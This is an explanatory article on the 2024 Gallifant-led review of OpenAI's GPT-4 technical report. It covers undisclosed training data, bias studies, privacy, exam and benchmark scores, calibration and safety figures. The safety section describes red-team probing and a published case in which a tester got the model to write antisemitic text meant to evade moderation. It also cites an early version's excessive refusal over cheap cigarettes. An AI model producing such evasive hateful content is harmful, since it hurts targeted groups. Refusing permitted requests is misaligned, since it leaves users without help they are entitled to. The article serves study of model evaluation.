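# The 2024 peer review of OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report and system card, led by Jack Gallifant

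## The GPT-4 report and how the group reviewed it

GPT-4 is a large language model, a program that learns from a vast quantity of text to predict the next word, and can therefore write, answer questions and follow instructions. OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, released it on 14 March 2023 with a technical report. Such reports are a company's own papers on its new models, usually posted online without journal review. On 18 January 2024, the journal PLOS Digital Health published an outside assessment of the report, *Peer review of GPT-4 technical report and systems card* (Gallifant, Fiske and colleagues, 2024). It treated the report as though OpenAI had submitted it for peer review, in which independent experts examine a paper, normally under an editor who can require answers and changes. The group wanted to know whether readers, especially those considering using GPT-4 in medicine,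 could judge the model from what OpenAI had written.

The reviewers praised the work behind the report and called it a step in the right direction. But they concluded that self-audit, in which a company evaluates its own model and reports the results, is not sufficient, and that OpenAI had left significant questions unaddressed.

Most of the group came from medicine and related fields. Jack Gallifant worked in critical care at Guy's and St Thomas' NHS Trust in London and at the Laboratory for Computational Physiology at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). The co-authors include Amelia Fiske, who works on the history and ethics of medicine in Munich, the MIT computer scientist Marzyeh Ghassemi and Robin Pierce of the law school at Exeter. Grants from the US National Institutes of Health supported Gallifant and another co-author, Leo Anthony Celi. The other declared funders are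 public agencies and non-profits, and according to the funding statement none of them had a role in the study's design or the decision to publish.

### What OpenAI published

The file is 98 pages long, but the main text takes up only about fourteen. There OpenAI described how it had predicted some of GPT-4's performance from far smaller models, gave the model's results on exams and standard benchmarks, listed known weaknesses and explained what it had done about the risks. Several pages of credits follow, arranged by team, though OpenAI is the only named author. The appendices cover the exam methods, a check for test questions that also appeared in the training data (the material a model learns from), and examples of the model interpreting images.

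The last appendix is the system card, which describes the model's risks, the tests for them and the safeguards added. (Gallifant and colleagues write "systems card".) It is longer than the rest of the report and covers twelve kinds of risk, including hallucination (fluent statements that are false or baseless), privacy, weapons, cybersecurity and users' overreliance on the model. Starting in August 2022, OpenAI recruited more than fifty outside specialists to attack and probe GPT-4. Much of the card compares an early version that had few safeguards with the version OpenAI launched. OpenAI excluded image input and customised versions of the model from the card.

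OpenAI disclosed very little about how it made GPT-4. The model first learned to predict text from publicly available data and data licensed from other companies. It then went through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), further training that rewards the answers human raters prefer. The report became notorious for the sentence that followed, in which OpenAI cited competition and safety as the reasons the report "contains no further details" about the model's architecture or size, the hardware and computing power behind it, or how the company built the dataset and trained the model.

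In the same passage, OpenAI said it was committed to independent auditing and planned to give more technical details to additional third parties, who could advise it on weighing secrecy against the scientific value of openness. Gallifant and colleagues loosely paraphrase this as a possible release "pending a legal process". OpenAI's promise is much weaker, since it covers only advisers the company chooses and does not commit it to publishing anything.

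Objections began within hours of the release. Ben Schmidt, vice-president of information design at Nomic AI, posted the paragraph on Twitter that day, and the thread spread widely. In *Calling it shut on OpenAI*, Schmidt (2023) wrote that nobody can make an informed decision about where a model should not be used without knowing the biases in its training data. The thread also included remarks on how odd the document looked, since OpenAI had used the template of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, but posted the document on its own website under the company's name.

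William Falcon, chief executive of the software company Lightning AI, made that mismatch his main complaint in an interview with the technology news site VentureBeat. He argued that people are skeptical when a company says its product is ten times faster, but a research paper that reports benchmark results is supposed to give others a way to validate them, and the GPT-4 report gave none. Falcon granted that OpenAI had every right to stop rivals from copying its model, but he objected to its attempt to "masquerade as research". Vice's *OpenAI's GPT-4 Is Closed Source and Shrouded in Secrecy* included similar criticism, including from Sasha Luccioni, a research scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, who found it hard to rely on results that she could neither verify nor replicate. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, defended the secrecy for the reasons given in the report.

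### How the group read it

These critics thought that OpenAI had made the report look like a scientific paper without accepting the obligations of one. Gallifant and colleagues also described it as written "in the style of a formal academic paper", and concluded that it could be peer reviewed like one. They aimed to assess the rigour, transparency and reproducibility of the report and its system card, and to map out research that would support the ethical use of AI in healthcare. Because of the second aim, their article goes well beyond OpenAI's text to discuss liability law and hospital practice.

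On 22 March 2023, eight days after the release, the group downloaded the report from the preprint server arXiv. They converted the file to Microsoft Word, added line numbers, turned it back into a PDF and made no other changes. The numbered copy is a supplement to the article, so readers can check the group's criticisms against the passages they cite. For example, the group cite lines 63 to 68 when they discuss OpenAI's account of the training data, and two further ranges for the names of the outside testers.

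The group then sought reviewers from different parts of the world and different professions. It had decided in advance that the review needed expertise in AI, natural language processing (the branch of computing that deals with human language), public health, law, policy, social science, healthcare research and bioethics.

Each reviewer received criteria drawn from two sources. One was a 2022 scoping review, a survey of the existing literature on a question, in which de Hond and colleagues gathered guidelines and quality criteria for AI prediction models in healthcare. The other was guidance on reviewing reports from the US National Academies, which advise the American government on science and medicine. Neither was written for general-purpose language models such as GPT-4, which lack the single purpose that a medical prediction model typically has and that can be explained to its users,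 such as estimating a patient's risk of a disease. Reviewers could also comment on any aspect of the document that the criteria didn't cover.

The reviewers read the GPT-4 report individually. The group then collected their comments, sorted them into categories and gave the result back to all the reviewers for a final reading. They report that they left out no responses.

Reading separately before pooling comments is sound practice, since it keeps one confident colleague from setting everyone's opinion. The published account would be stronger if it showed the results of those separate readings. The three supplementary files contain the numbered report, profiles of the reviewers, and the criteria and prompts, but not the individual reviews. The article also doesn't give the number of reviewers who raised each point or record any disagreement. Readers therefore can't tell whether a criticism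 of OpenAI's handling of uncertainty, for example, came from all the reviewers or from a single specialist.

The findings rest on feedback from 12 reviewers in 6 countries and 4 continents, but the article lists 13 authors, and Gallifant and colleagues do not explain the difference. The authors' institutions are in 7 countries (Britain, Canada, Colombia, Germany, New Zealand, Uganda and the United States) on 5 continents. One author may have helped with the article without submitting a review, which would account for all three differences if that author was the only one from a particular country and continent. Geographical diversity matters to the group's argument, and the group has some on either count, though it is weighted heavily towards American universities and hospitals.

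The article appeared in January 2024, but its reference list suggests that the group did most of the work in the spring of 2023. They consulted nearly all of their online sources between the end of March and 21 April that year, then went back to two pages on European legislation in August and September to update some of the law.

### What the group found

In the journal the review fills fifteen pages, and Gallifant and colleagues condense it into a table of two strengths and five limitations.

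Both strengths reflect OpenAI's effort and candour. The company spent considerable time and money on a detailed account of GPT-4's performance, knowing that few of the model's users would read it. It also produced a system card that explores risks, describes measures against them and proposes a framework for evaluating models.

The limitations are these:

- Outsiders know too little about the training data and the training process to tell how far GPT-4 has absorbed biases, or the interests of the companies that supplied data.
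- Users receive no estimate of how confident to be in a given answer, although the model's performance varies from subject to subject, and this is especially troublesome in settings such as healthcare.
- Personal, sensitive or legally protected material in the training data could resurface in answers to other users, and OpenAI should acknowledge the concern.
- Several teams, some of them external, need to take part in the design, evaluation and oversight of such models, because competition may otherwise win out over privacy and the control of bias.
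- People from around the world should help to decide which answers count as appropriate, or the model may lock in the values of whoever trained it.

OpenAI could have addressed the complaints about data, uncertainty and privacy at least partly by adding to its report. The call for more teams and wider representation concerns how a company should build and govern a model, so a longer report would not have met it. A journal's reviewers would seldom ask for such changes, since they judge finished work and can rarely require it to be redone with different people.

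### How this differs from a journal's review

The group call their work an "open peer review", and its individual readings and written criteria do resemble the usual procedure. But it lacks the leverage that journal reviewers have. Researchers who submit a manuscript want the journal to publish it, and the editor can make publication depend on how they answer the reviewers. Reviewers have this leverage even though they work in private. Under PLOS Digital Health's *reviewer guidelines*, they must keep manuscripts and correspondence confidential unless the editor has agreed otherwise.

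OpenAI did not submit its report to PLOS Digital Health, which published the review. Gallifant's group chose the document, found the reviewers and wrote up the results themselves, with no editor mediating between them and OpenAI. GPT-4 was already on the market when they began reading. When a journal's reviewer asks what is in a dataset, the authors have to answer or explain why they will not, but this group could only record that OpenAI had not said. The company had no duty to respond, and no public reply is known. The journal's editors decided whether to accept the group's article, but they could request changes only to that article, not to OpenAI's report.

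"Document review" is a more exact name for what took place. Outside experts judged a published report without special access to the model, and OpenAI had no duty to reply. The reviewers lacked leverage, but anyone can read their comments, check them against the numbered lines and dispute them, whereas confidential comments would have reached only an editor and OpenAI.

Gallifant and colleagues acknowledge much of this. They recognise that OpenAI did not write the report for formal peer review, which makes it a little unfair to fault the report for falling short of that standard. They say that their concerns involve the whole industry, not one company. Their panel was varied, but they do not consider it complete and invite other groups to add what it missed. They also say that reviewing a document is only a small part of the open scientific scrutiny that a technology like this needs.

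The most serious limit the reviewers admit is that, like almost everyone outside OpenAI, they had restricted access to GPT-4 and had to rely mainly on what the company's own researchers had written about it. They report no experiments on the model. They can therefore show that OpenAI left something out or that a claim in the report lacks support, but not whether GPT-4 is in fact biased, badly calibrated or prone to leaking personal data. They acknowledge this limit for bias, calling outside judgements of the model "speculative" for as long as the data stay hidden.

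## Undisclosed training data, bias and privacy

Secrecy about training comes first among the limitations in the review's table, and several of the other complaints depend on it. The group's reasoning is spread over several parts of the article, but it comes down to this:

1. A model's answers reflect the text it learned from and the preferences of the people who rated its answers during RLHF.
2. OpenAI disclosed neither the text nor who the raters were and what the company told them.
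3. So outsiders can't know how biased GPT-4 is, or where its biases come from.

Gallifant and colleagues point to earlier research, co-written by Ghassemi, in which a language model generated text that sent agitated Black patients to prison and equivalent white patients to hospital. They expect raters to influence the model too, since people with different backgrounds or agendas will favour different answers. OpenAI disclosed at least one choice about which answers to favour. It trained GPT-4 to withhold harmful advice, then corrected the model to allow advice that is harmful but legal, such as where to find cheap tobacco. The reviewers complain that OpenAI never explained the principles behind that distinction.

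OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) almost completely supports the group's second premise. It describes the text used for pre-training (the text-prediction stage) in half a sentence. The one set of raters it describes compared GPT-4 with its predecessor, GPT-3.5. OpenAI showed them both models' responses to 5,214 prompts from real users, in random order and without identifying the models, and asked which response the user would have wanted. They preferred GPT-4's on 70.2% of the prompts. This blind test was a sensible way to compare the finished models, but it provides no information about the people whose preferences shaped GPT-4 during training. Elsewhere in the report, OpenAI blamed some unwanted behaviour on instructions to raters that were not specific enough, so an outside reader would want to see those instructions.

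The group also suspect OpenAI of trimming what it did disclose. They say the source files of early drafts show large cuts to the sections on "Toxic Content", but they give no reference for this, and people cut drafts for many reasons.

### Data from other companies

OpenAI mentions data licensed from third-party providers but doesn't name any. The reviewers ask whether these providers obtained the data legally and know what OpenAI uses it for. They add that GPT-4 might work against the interests of a company that supplied its data, or that a supplier might want the model to learn a view of the world that suits the supplier.

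These are good questions, but the group's answers are conjecture. They name no supplier and give no example of GPT-4 repeating a supplier's views. They also guess that OpenAI probably meant data for benchmark preparation, which fits badly with OpenAI's text, where licensed data are listed with internet data as pre-training material. The worry about consent is stronger for the people who wrote the licensed text than for the companies that supplied it, because the companies agreed to a deal that the writers may never have heard of.

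The group had reason to think a developer could disclose more, since Google had described the training data and evaluation of its medical model Med-PaLM in detail. The chipmaker Nvidia and the University of Florida, where one of the review's co-authors works, had done the same for their model GatorTron. Google had also assembled MultiMedQA, a set of medical question-answering tests for comparing models. OpenAI and Microsoft ran GPT-4 on those tests but published only summary statistics and individual examples, with no systematic set of prompts and responses for others to check.

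The comparison is a little unfair to OpenAI, because a company gives away less by documenting a specialist model than by documenting its main product. But the reviewers were thinking of hospitals, and a hospital choosing between these models in 2023 would have known far more about the two medical ones.

### Measuring bias from outside

The group makes two claims in its conclusion, one about how biased GPT-4 is and one about where the bias comes from. The first is too strong, because researchers can test whether a model treats patients differently without seeing its training data. They can change the patient's race, keep everything else the same and see whether the answer changes.

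Zack, Lehman and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-4 for bias in *Assessing the potential of GPT-4 to perpetuate racial and gender biases*, at about the time the review appeared. Two of the reviewers, Celi and Judy Gichoya, were on that team. In July 2023, the team searched the medical database PubMed and found 68 publications on GPT-4, none of which had tried to quantify its biases. So Gallifant's group, which did most of its work that spring, had good grounds for calling outside judgements speculative.

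The team first asked GPT-4 to invent patients with each of 18 diagnoses. They used ten differently worded prompts, ran each 100 times, and compared the resulting 1,000 patients per disease with real US figures. The model exaggerated known differences between groups for 89% of the diseases, according to Brigham and Women's Hospital's press release *Study Assesses GPT-4's Potential to Perpetuate Racial, Gender Biases* (2023). Sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease, is more common in women and in Black people, but GPT-4 described a Black woman 81% of the time.

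The team then tested GPT-4 on 19 teaching cases, chosen because race and gender should not alter the list of likely diagnoses. They varied only those details and ran each version 25 times. In 37% of the cases, the change significantly affected how well GPT-4 ranked the correct diagnosis. In a case of pulmonary embolism (a blood clot in the lung), for example, it ranked panic or anxiety as a more likely explanation for women than for men. The team also adapted eight vignettes that other researchers had written to detect implicit bias in nurses, and used them in 4,800 queries about matters such as a patient's honesty or pain. GPT-4's answers differed significantly by race, ethnicity or gender on 23% of the questions.

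These percentages date from December 2023, and the journal corrected the paper in June 2024. OpenAI has long since replaced the model they describe, but they remain historical evidence that outsiders could find and measure bias in GPT-4 without seeing its training data.

Such tests detect only the biases that testers look for. *Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models*, a systematic review, covers both the results of Zack and colleagues and a study by Ito and colleagues, who found no significant difference in GPT-4's diagnostic accuracy between racial and ethnic groups. Both can be right, because a model may give the correct diagnosis equally often for every group and still rank the alternatives differently or describe the typical patient in stereotyped terms. A hospital that read only Ito's study could miss those biases.

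Output tests also don't identify the cause of a bias, and on this point the group's argument holds. The sarcoidosis result could come from medical teaching cases, from the web at large or from raters who found the stereotyped patient more convincing. The remedy depends on the cause. OpenAI could rewrite its instructions to raters fairly easily, but rebalancing the internet text it trains on would be harder.

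Gallifant, Fiske and Celi later worked with Shan Chen and others on *Cross-Care* (2024), a study that used The Pile, a large public collection of text on which developers had trained several models. They counted how often its documents mention a disease together with a demographic group, then compared the counts with real prevalence in the United States and with the models' outputs. The disease rates across demographic groups implied by the models' outputs differed substantially from the real ones. Nobody outside OpenAI could have done the same for GPT-4, because the method requires counting words in the training data, which OpenAI has not disclosed.

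But even full disclosure would not let a reader predict a model's biases from its data. *Building Trust in Clinical LLMs* (2025) trained models of different designs on different collections of text, including a healthcare collection of 89 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), and tested how readily they prescribed opioids to different groups. The prescribing patterns varied with both the data and the design, often unpredictably. Models trained on the healthcare text overprescribed for Native American and Middle Eastern patients and underprescribed for the elderly, while models trained on general web text did not show this pattern. These results support the group's first premise, that the data matter, but a hospital with a complete inventory of GPT-4's sources would still have needed to test the model.

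### Competition, safety and stopgaps

OpenAI's two reasons for secrecy, competition and safety, do not justify hiding data equally well. Sutskever more or less conceded this in an interview with The Verge the day after the release. He said that GPT-4 had taken most of the company a long time to build and that many other companies wanted to do the same. He regarded training data as a form of technology, which OpenAI withheld for much the same reason as the model's size. He considered safety a less important reason than competition at the time, but expected it to become more important as models grew more powerful.

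OpenAI had a real competitive reason to withhold details of its training data, since a rival that knew which mixture of sources worked best could skip many expensive experiments. It is much harder to see how a rough breakdown of the raters by country and profession could help anyone do harm or build a competing model.

Gallifant and colleagues grant that competition may justify some of OpenAI's secrecy, but argue that people could be harmed in the meantime, and that harms this grave justify expecting "more adequate stopgap measures" from the company. They don't specify those measures there, though their later recommendations include a mechanism for closer scrutiny of sources and an accountability framework that would warn users against particular applications. The obvious stopgap would be to let an outside auditor inspect the data in confidence, and their argument would have been stronger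 if they had held OpenAI to its promise about third parties.

The risk of copyright suits may also have discouraged OpenAI from describing its training data, though its report does not mention this. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) suggest that such suits deter companies from disclosure because a list of sources could help plaintiffs. They note that Anthropic, a rival of OpenAI, settled one such case for $1.5 billion. That case involved pirated books, which makes the reviewers' question about illegally obtained data more plausible than it might have seemed in 2023. The review discusses copyright only briefly, mentioning that protected text could resurface and that owners may have claims over the use of their work in training.

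### Privacy

OpenAI said it removed personal information from the training data where feasible, and monitored and rejected requests to identify people. The reviewers accept that these precautions limit direct attempts at this, but object that a person can remain identifiable after a company removes their name.

Suppose a hospital releases a record that gives only an age, a town and a rare diagnosis, and a local newspaper reports on a fundraiser for someone who matches. Anyone with both documents can put a name to the record. A model trained on vast amounts of public and licensed text may have learned from both. Without knowing what the dataset contained, outsiders can't judge whether OpenAI's cleaning of it worked.

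Gallifant and colleagues write that existing agreements for sharing patient data assume a certain level of risk, so if language models raise that risk, patients may need to consent again or regulators may need to intervene. They add that clinicians may type patient details into prompts, which the developer could then use to train later models.

The American health privacy law HIPAA (the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act) applies to "covered entities", chiefly healthcare providers and insurers, and a company that offers a chatbot to the public is not one. The group conclude that the law's reach is probably too narrow. They do not discuss the contractors that HIPAA calls business associates. A hospital that sends patient records to an AI company can bring the company under the law by contract, but the contract protects only those records. It does not cover what the model had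 already learned from other sources, which is the group's main concern.

The review reports no case of GPT-4 exposing anyone's medical history. Its closest example is news of employees leaking confidential company data, a risk that comes more from what people type into a chatbot than from what the model learned in training. The reviewers did establish that OpenAI asked readers to trust its handling of personal data without giving them a way to check it.

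### Disclosure since GPT-4

OpenAI tells outsiders little more about its data now than it did in 2023. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, compiled by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores AI companies on whether they disclose 100 pieces of information about their main models. In the latest edition (December 2025), the 13 companies averaged 40.69, compared with 58 in 2024. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes this as a decline in transparency, but the two averages are not directly comparable because Wan and colleagues had replaced 55 of the indicators, made several others stricter and kept only 9 unchanged. Still, some of the fall reflects less disclosure. Meta, for example, published no technical report for its Llama 4 model, as Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) points out.

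Training data remained one of the areas where companies scored lowest. They earned on average 31% of the points for saying how they acquired their data, and 15% for describing its size, languages and other properties. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, which scores OpenAI's o3 model, credits the company with one of 20 data indicators, for naming its web crawler and explaining how website owners can block it. According to the report, OpenAI did not disclose its licensed sources, the languages in the data, or the instructions, pay and location of the people who produce training data. Since GPT-4, OpenAI had added only a mention of information from users, human trainers and researchers to its description of its sources, and the scorers found the description too vague to earn a point. OpenAI's overall score fell 14 points between 2024 and 2025. It has dropped from second to fifth among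 the six companies scored in every edition, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025).

IBM, by contrast, scored 95 and met every data indicator. It is the only company in the index that gives outsiders access to its training data and describes the data in enough detail for others to replicate them. IBM sells mainly to businesses, which may care more about documentation than chatbot users do. Still, its score suggests that a developer can be open and remain commercially viable.

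Models that anyone can download may also have undisclosed training data. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the training data information required by the standard definition of open-source AI. A study like *Cross-Care* would be difficult to conduct on any of them. Outside this group, some developers have disclosed more, including a Swiss public consortium that released its model with its data and training code.

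The European Union has since made some disclosure compulsory. Gallifant and colleagues had noted that legislators were adding a transparency rule on copyrighted training material to the draft AI Act. Article 53 of the final law requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of the content they used for training. The duty took effect in August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce it with fines since August 2026. Developers have until August 2027 to comply for models already on the market when the duty began.

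Under the Commission's template, larger companies list the top 10% of the internet domains they scraped, by volume of content. For data licensed from rights holders, they report only whether they have such licences and what type of content these cover. A hospital could therefore learn which websites supplied most of a model's text, but not which publishers had licensed their archives to the developer.

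## Test scores, uncertainty and safety claims

OpenAI disclosed far more about how GPT-4 performed than about how it made the model, so the reviewers had performance results to judge. They doubted that exam scores predict how the model performs in real use, wanted users to know how much to trust an answer, and questioned whose values the safety work reflected.

### Exams

Gallifant's group accept that researchers commonly use multiple-choice exams to gauge a model's grasp of language, but they find it unclear which real task the exams represent. They point out that people often ask a chatbot for short written answers, which multiple-choice exams don't test.

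This account of OpenAI's testing is incomplete. OpenAI also gave GPT-4 free-response questions, including those from the Advanced Placement (AP) exams that American pupils take for university credit. Outside contractors experienced in marking such essays graded the answers that tested writing, and OpenAI graded the others against official rubrics.

The criticism does hold for medicine, however. The only medical exam in OpenAI's table of results is the Medical Knowledge Self-Assessment Program, a bank of study questions for doctors. All 1,080 questions that OpenAI used were multiple choice. GPT-4 got 75% right, against 53% for GPT-3.5. OpenAI gave no percentile, so a reader can't tell how doctors would have done. Also, a doctor who asks GPT-4 about a patient has no list of options that is sure to include the correct answer.

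The reviewers overstated GPT-4's test scores. Their introduction says that it scored in the top 10% of test takers "across numerous bodies of knowledge". OpenAI made the top 10% claim only about the American bar exam, and GPT-4's other results vary widely.

| Exam | GPT-4's percentile | GPT-3.5's percentile |
|---|---|---|
| GRE Verbal (graduate admissions) | about 99th | about 63rd |
| Uniform Bar Exam | about 90th | about 10th |
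| LSAT (law school admissions) | about 88th | about 40th |
| GRE Writing | about 54th | about 54th |
| AP Calculus BC | 43rd–59th | 0–7th |
| AP English Literature | 8th–22nd | 8th–22nd |
| Codeforces (competitive programming) | below 5th | below 5th |

OpenAI gave percentiles for 26 results. Five put GPT-4 in roughly the top tenth. Another eight are top marks in AP exams. So many candidates achieve these marks that their possible percentile ranges start between the 82nd and 89th percentiles.

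### The bar exam percentile

Even GPT-4's bar exam percentile is doubtful. Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, noticed that OpenAI cited score distributions for its other percentiles but not for this one. Gallifant's group could have spotted the omission from the text alone, but supplying the missing distribution required outside data because the organisation that writes the exam publishes no percentiles.

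Martínez found a possible origin for the 90th-percentile figure in an early draft by the researchers who had run the simulated exam. They mentioned in a footnote that GPT-4's score approached the 90th percentile on a chart from a recent sitting. GPT-4 scored 298 out of 400, and a chart for the February 2019 exam in Illinois puts a score of 300 at the 90th percentile. But most people who sit the exam in February have already failed it in July, and repeat candidates score much lower. On the July chart, GPT-4's score is at about the 68th percentile.

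Martínez also estimated how GPT-4 compares with people taking the exam for the first time. Their average is about 287.6, and Martínez assumed that their scores follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), using New York's pass rate to work out its width. On that curve about 31% of first-time candidates score below 270, which implies a standard deviation of roughly 35 points. GPT-4's score is about 10 points above the average, or 0.3 standard deviations, and some 62% of the curve lies below that. If the comparison includes only people who reached 270, the most common pass mark, GPT-4 drops to about the 45th percentile. (The abstract gives the 48th, which is the figure in Martínez's tables for a score of 300.)

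Martínez gave GPT-4 the multiple-choice half of the exam 50 times, and it averaged 75.6% correct, almost the same as the 75.7% in the original study. The wording of the request affected the score more than chance did. When Martínez simply asked GPT-4 to answer each question, it got 70.9% right, but detailed instructions and worked examples raised this to 79.5%. Among first-time candidates, those scores are at the 64th and 87th percentiles for this half of the exam. Someone who types a plain question into a chatbot is likely to get accuracy closer to the lower figure, which supports the reviewers' point about real use.

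GPT-4's score on the written half of the bar exam is much less certain. The researchers who graded its essays were lawyers, but they reported no training as bar examiners and no official rubric. They compared the essays with good answers from Maryland whose marks are unknown. GPT-4's true score could be higher or lower than the one they gave. Taken at face value, their score puts GPT-4's writing at about the 15th percentile among people who passed.

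VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?* reports that the original researchers reject Martínez's conclusion. But much of the disagreement is about whom to compare GPT-4 with. Most readers of "top 10% of test takers" would have pictured people taking the exam in an ordinary summer sitting, so the 68th percentile is the fairer figure.

### Contamination and drug names

High scores can also mislead if the test questions were in the training data, a problem known as contamination. To check for this, OpenAI took three random 50-character strings from each question, ignoring spaces and punctuation, and searched for them in the pre-training data. It then recalculated each exam score without the questions it had found and reported the lower of the two scores. The search found none of the bar exam questions, 19% of the medical questions and 39% of the LSAT questions. With those questions removed, GPT-4's medical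 score stayed the same and its LSAT score rose.

OpenAI concluded that contamination had very little effect, but acknowledged that its search could miss a question worded slightly differently in the training data and that it had not explicitly checked the data used for RLHF. Nobody outside the company can repeat the search.

Outsiders can alter the questions instead. In *Language Models are Surprisingly Fragile to Drug Names in Biomedical Benchmarks*, Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2024) replaced generic drug names with brand names (for example, acetaminophen with Tylenol) in 726 questions from two standard medical tests, MedQA and MedMCQA. Physicians on the team removed questions in which the swap caused an error or ambiguity, so the right answers stayed the same.

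Accuracy fell by an average of 4% across the models the team tested. Llama-3-70B, an open model from Meta, dropped from 76.6% to 69.7%, and GPT-4 from 92.0% to 89.4%. The larger models matched brand names to generic ones over 97% of the time when the team tested this directly, so an inability to match the names doesn't explain the drop.

The team suspected that the models had memorised test questions. They searched Dolma, an open collection of 3.1 trillion tokens, and found overlaps with 99% of the MedQA test questions and 34% of those in MedMCQA. But the models' scores fell further on MedMCQA, despite the smaller overlap. Perhaps a model that has memorised a question can still recognise it after the swap, but then memorisation would protect the model from the change. The team also tested OLMo, a model trained only on Dolma, and its MedQA score did not fall. However, that score was only 31%,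 and guessing among four options would earn 25%, so it had little room to fall. Gallifant, Chen and colleagues acknowledge that Dolma is just a stand-in for the other models' training data.

GPT-4's result may also be unreliable. In the same study GPT-3.5 scored 97.3%, well above GPT-4 and the newer GPT-4o, although it had trailed GPT-4 by 22 points on OpenAI's medical exam. The team may have run or scored the commercial models incorrectly. The drops among open models are more convincing, because every one with at least seven billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) did worse after the swap.

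The study is weak evidence that GPT-4 had memorised its medical tests, but good evidence that medical scores can depend on wording that should make no difference. In *MedFuzz*, Microsoft researchers Ness, Helm and colleagues similarly warn that high benchmark accuracy does not imply that a model will perform as well in a clinic. One of them, Eric Horvitz, had also helped to run GPT-4 on the medical tests that Gallifant's group discuss.

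*When helpfulness backfires* (2025) used the drug names from the swapping study to test whether models would reject illogical requests about medicines. The models often complied even when they had the knowledge to recognise the mistake. Exams don't test this because their questions are supposed to make sense, so a model can score well without having to reject any.

### Confidence in an answer

Gallifant's group wanted users to see a confidence estimate for each response and the reasoning or source behind that response. OpenAI had advised great care in high-stakes settings, and its policies prohibited using its models to offer health advice. But the reviewers pointed to medical products already linked to GPT-4, including one for clinical notes that Microsoft and its subsidiary Nuance announced six days after the model's release.

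OpenAI did publish one result about confidence. It concerned calibration, which is how closely a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. A model that gives 100 answers with 90% confidence in each is well calibrated at that level if 90 are right, and overconfident by 20 percentage points if only 70 are. Good calibration doesn't require high accuracy. If a model guesses at random among four options and reports 25% confidence each time, it is perfectly calibrated even though its guesses are useless.

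OpenAI measured calibration on part of MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. It treated the probability GPT-4 assigned to each option as the model's confidence, grouped the options by that probability and checked how often they were correct. Confidence matched accuracy closely before RLHF and other post-training, but significantly less closely afterwards.

The reviewers don't discuss this finding, though it is the best support for their complaint in OpenAI's report. The public received the version trained with RLHF, which had worse calibration, meaning that its confidence was a poorer guide to whether an answer was right. RLHF barely raised GPT-4's average on the multiple-choice exams, from 73.7% to 74.0%, but it had other benefits, including much better results on a test of common misconceptions.

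Restoring the original calibration would not have given the reviewers what they wanted. Calibration is measured across many answers, but a doctor has to decide whether to trust a particular one. The probabilities were also for multiple-choice options, and someone reading a paragraph from GPT-4 sees no probabilities. Even if OpenAI displayed them, they would measure how likely the model was to choose those words, and the same fact can be worded in many ways. A paragraph may also contain five claims, only one of them wrong. A model that is well calibrated on a general test could still be overconfident about drug doses.

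Cautious wording is a poor substitute for a confidence score. OpenAI reported early evidence that GPT-4's hedging might make users rely on it too much, because they came to trust its caution. A confidence score could have the same effect if users mistook it for a guarantee.

Gallifant's group recommends designing standards of confidence before models enter high-risk settings, but doesn't propose one. A usable standard would have to name the task and the error rate a hospital could accept. For instance, it might require that at least 98 of every 100 dosing answers a model marks as safe to use be correct when tested on the hospital's own cases. It would also need to limit how often the model declines to answer, since otherwise a developer could meet it with a model that rarely answers.

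### Guessing in 2026

Leading models still often guess rather than decline to answer. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures this with *AA-Omniscience*, a benchmark of 6,000 factual questions in six fields. It rewards correct answers and penalises wrong ones, so declining scores better than a wrong guess. Scores run from −100 to 100, and zero means as many wrong answers as right ones. In the first results, only four of 40 models scored above zero and the best reached 13, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has since reached 44.

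Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 43 and had the highest accuracy, 67%. If the score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, as its scale suggests, the model got about 24 of every 100 questions wrong and declined to answer at most 9. It therefore gave a wrong answer instead of declining on nearly three-quarters of the questions it did not get right. Artificial Analysis calls this share the "hallucination rate".

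A low rate would matter to a hospital, but it means little without the model's accuracy. A model can achieve a low rate by declining nearly every question it can't answer correctly, even if it can answer very few. The lowest rate on one list of Artificial Analysis' results, 1%, belonged to MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model.

Declining to answer is a crude form of the signal the reviewers asked for. It warns users about some questions but doesn't help them find errors in the answers they do receive. Chatbots that search the web now often link to sources, which meets another part of the request, but users still have to open the page to check whether it supports the answer.

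### Safety figures

OpenAI's main safety figures compare GPT-4 with GPT-3.5. OpenAI reported that GPT-4 was 82% less likely to respond to requests for disallowed content, and that it followed company policy 29% more often when handling sensitive requests, such as those for medical advice. On RealToxicityPrompts, a set of prompts that tests whether models produce abusive text, GPT-4's output was toxic 0.73% of the time, against 6.48% for GPT-3.5. OpenAI had also used findings from the fifty-odd outside experts who attacked and probed the model, a practice called red teaming, in its safety training.

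Despite these large improvements, GPT-4 did not always refuse. If GPT-3.5 had answered 40 of 100 forbidden requests, for example, an 82% cut would still leave about seven. OpenAI acknowledged this and published some of the launch version's failures. When a tester asked for a way to express hatred of Jews that Twitter would not remove, the model wrote a sentence expressing dislike of people who follow Judaism.

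OpenAI wrote both the content policy and the internal tests of whether GPT-4 followed it. The results are therefore good evidence that training made the model follow OpenAI's rules more closely, but they can't show that the rules were right. The reviewers questioned whether they were right in the case of cheap cigarettes.

An early version of GPT-4 refused to tell a user where to find cheap cigarettes. The later version said it could not endorse smoking, but suggested discount shops, duty-free shops, websites and Native American reservations, where tobacco is often tax-free. It ended by advising the user to quit. OpenAI presented the change as a fix for excessive refusals.

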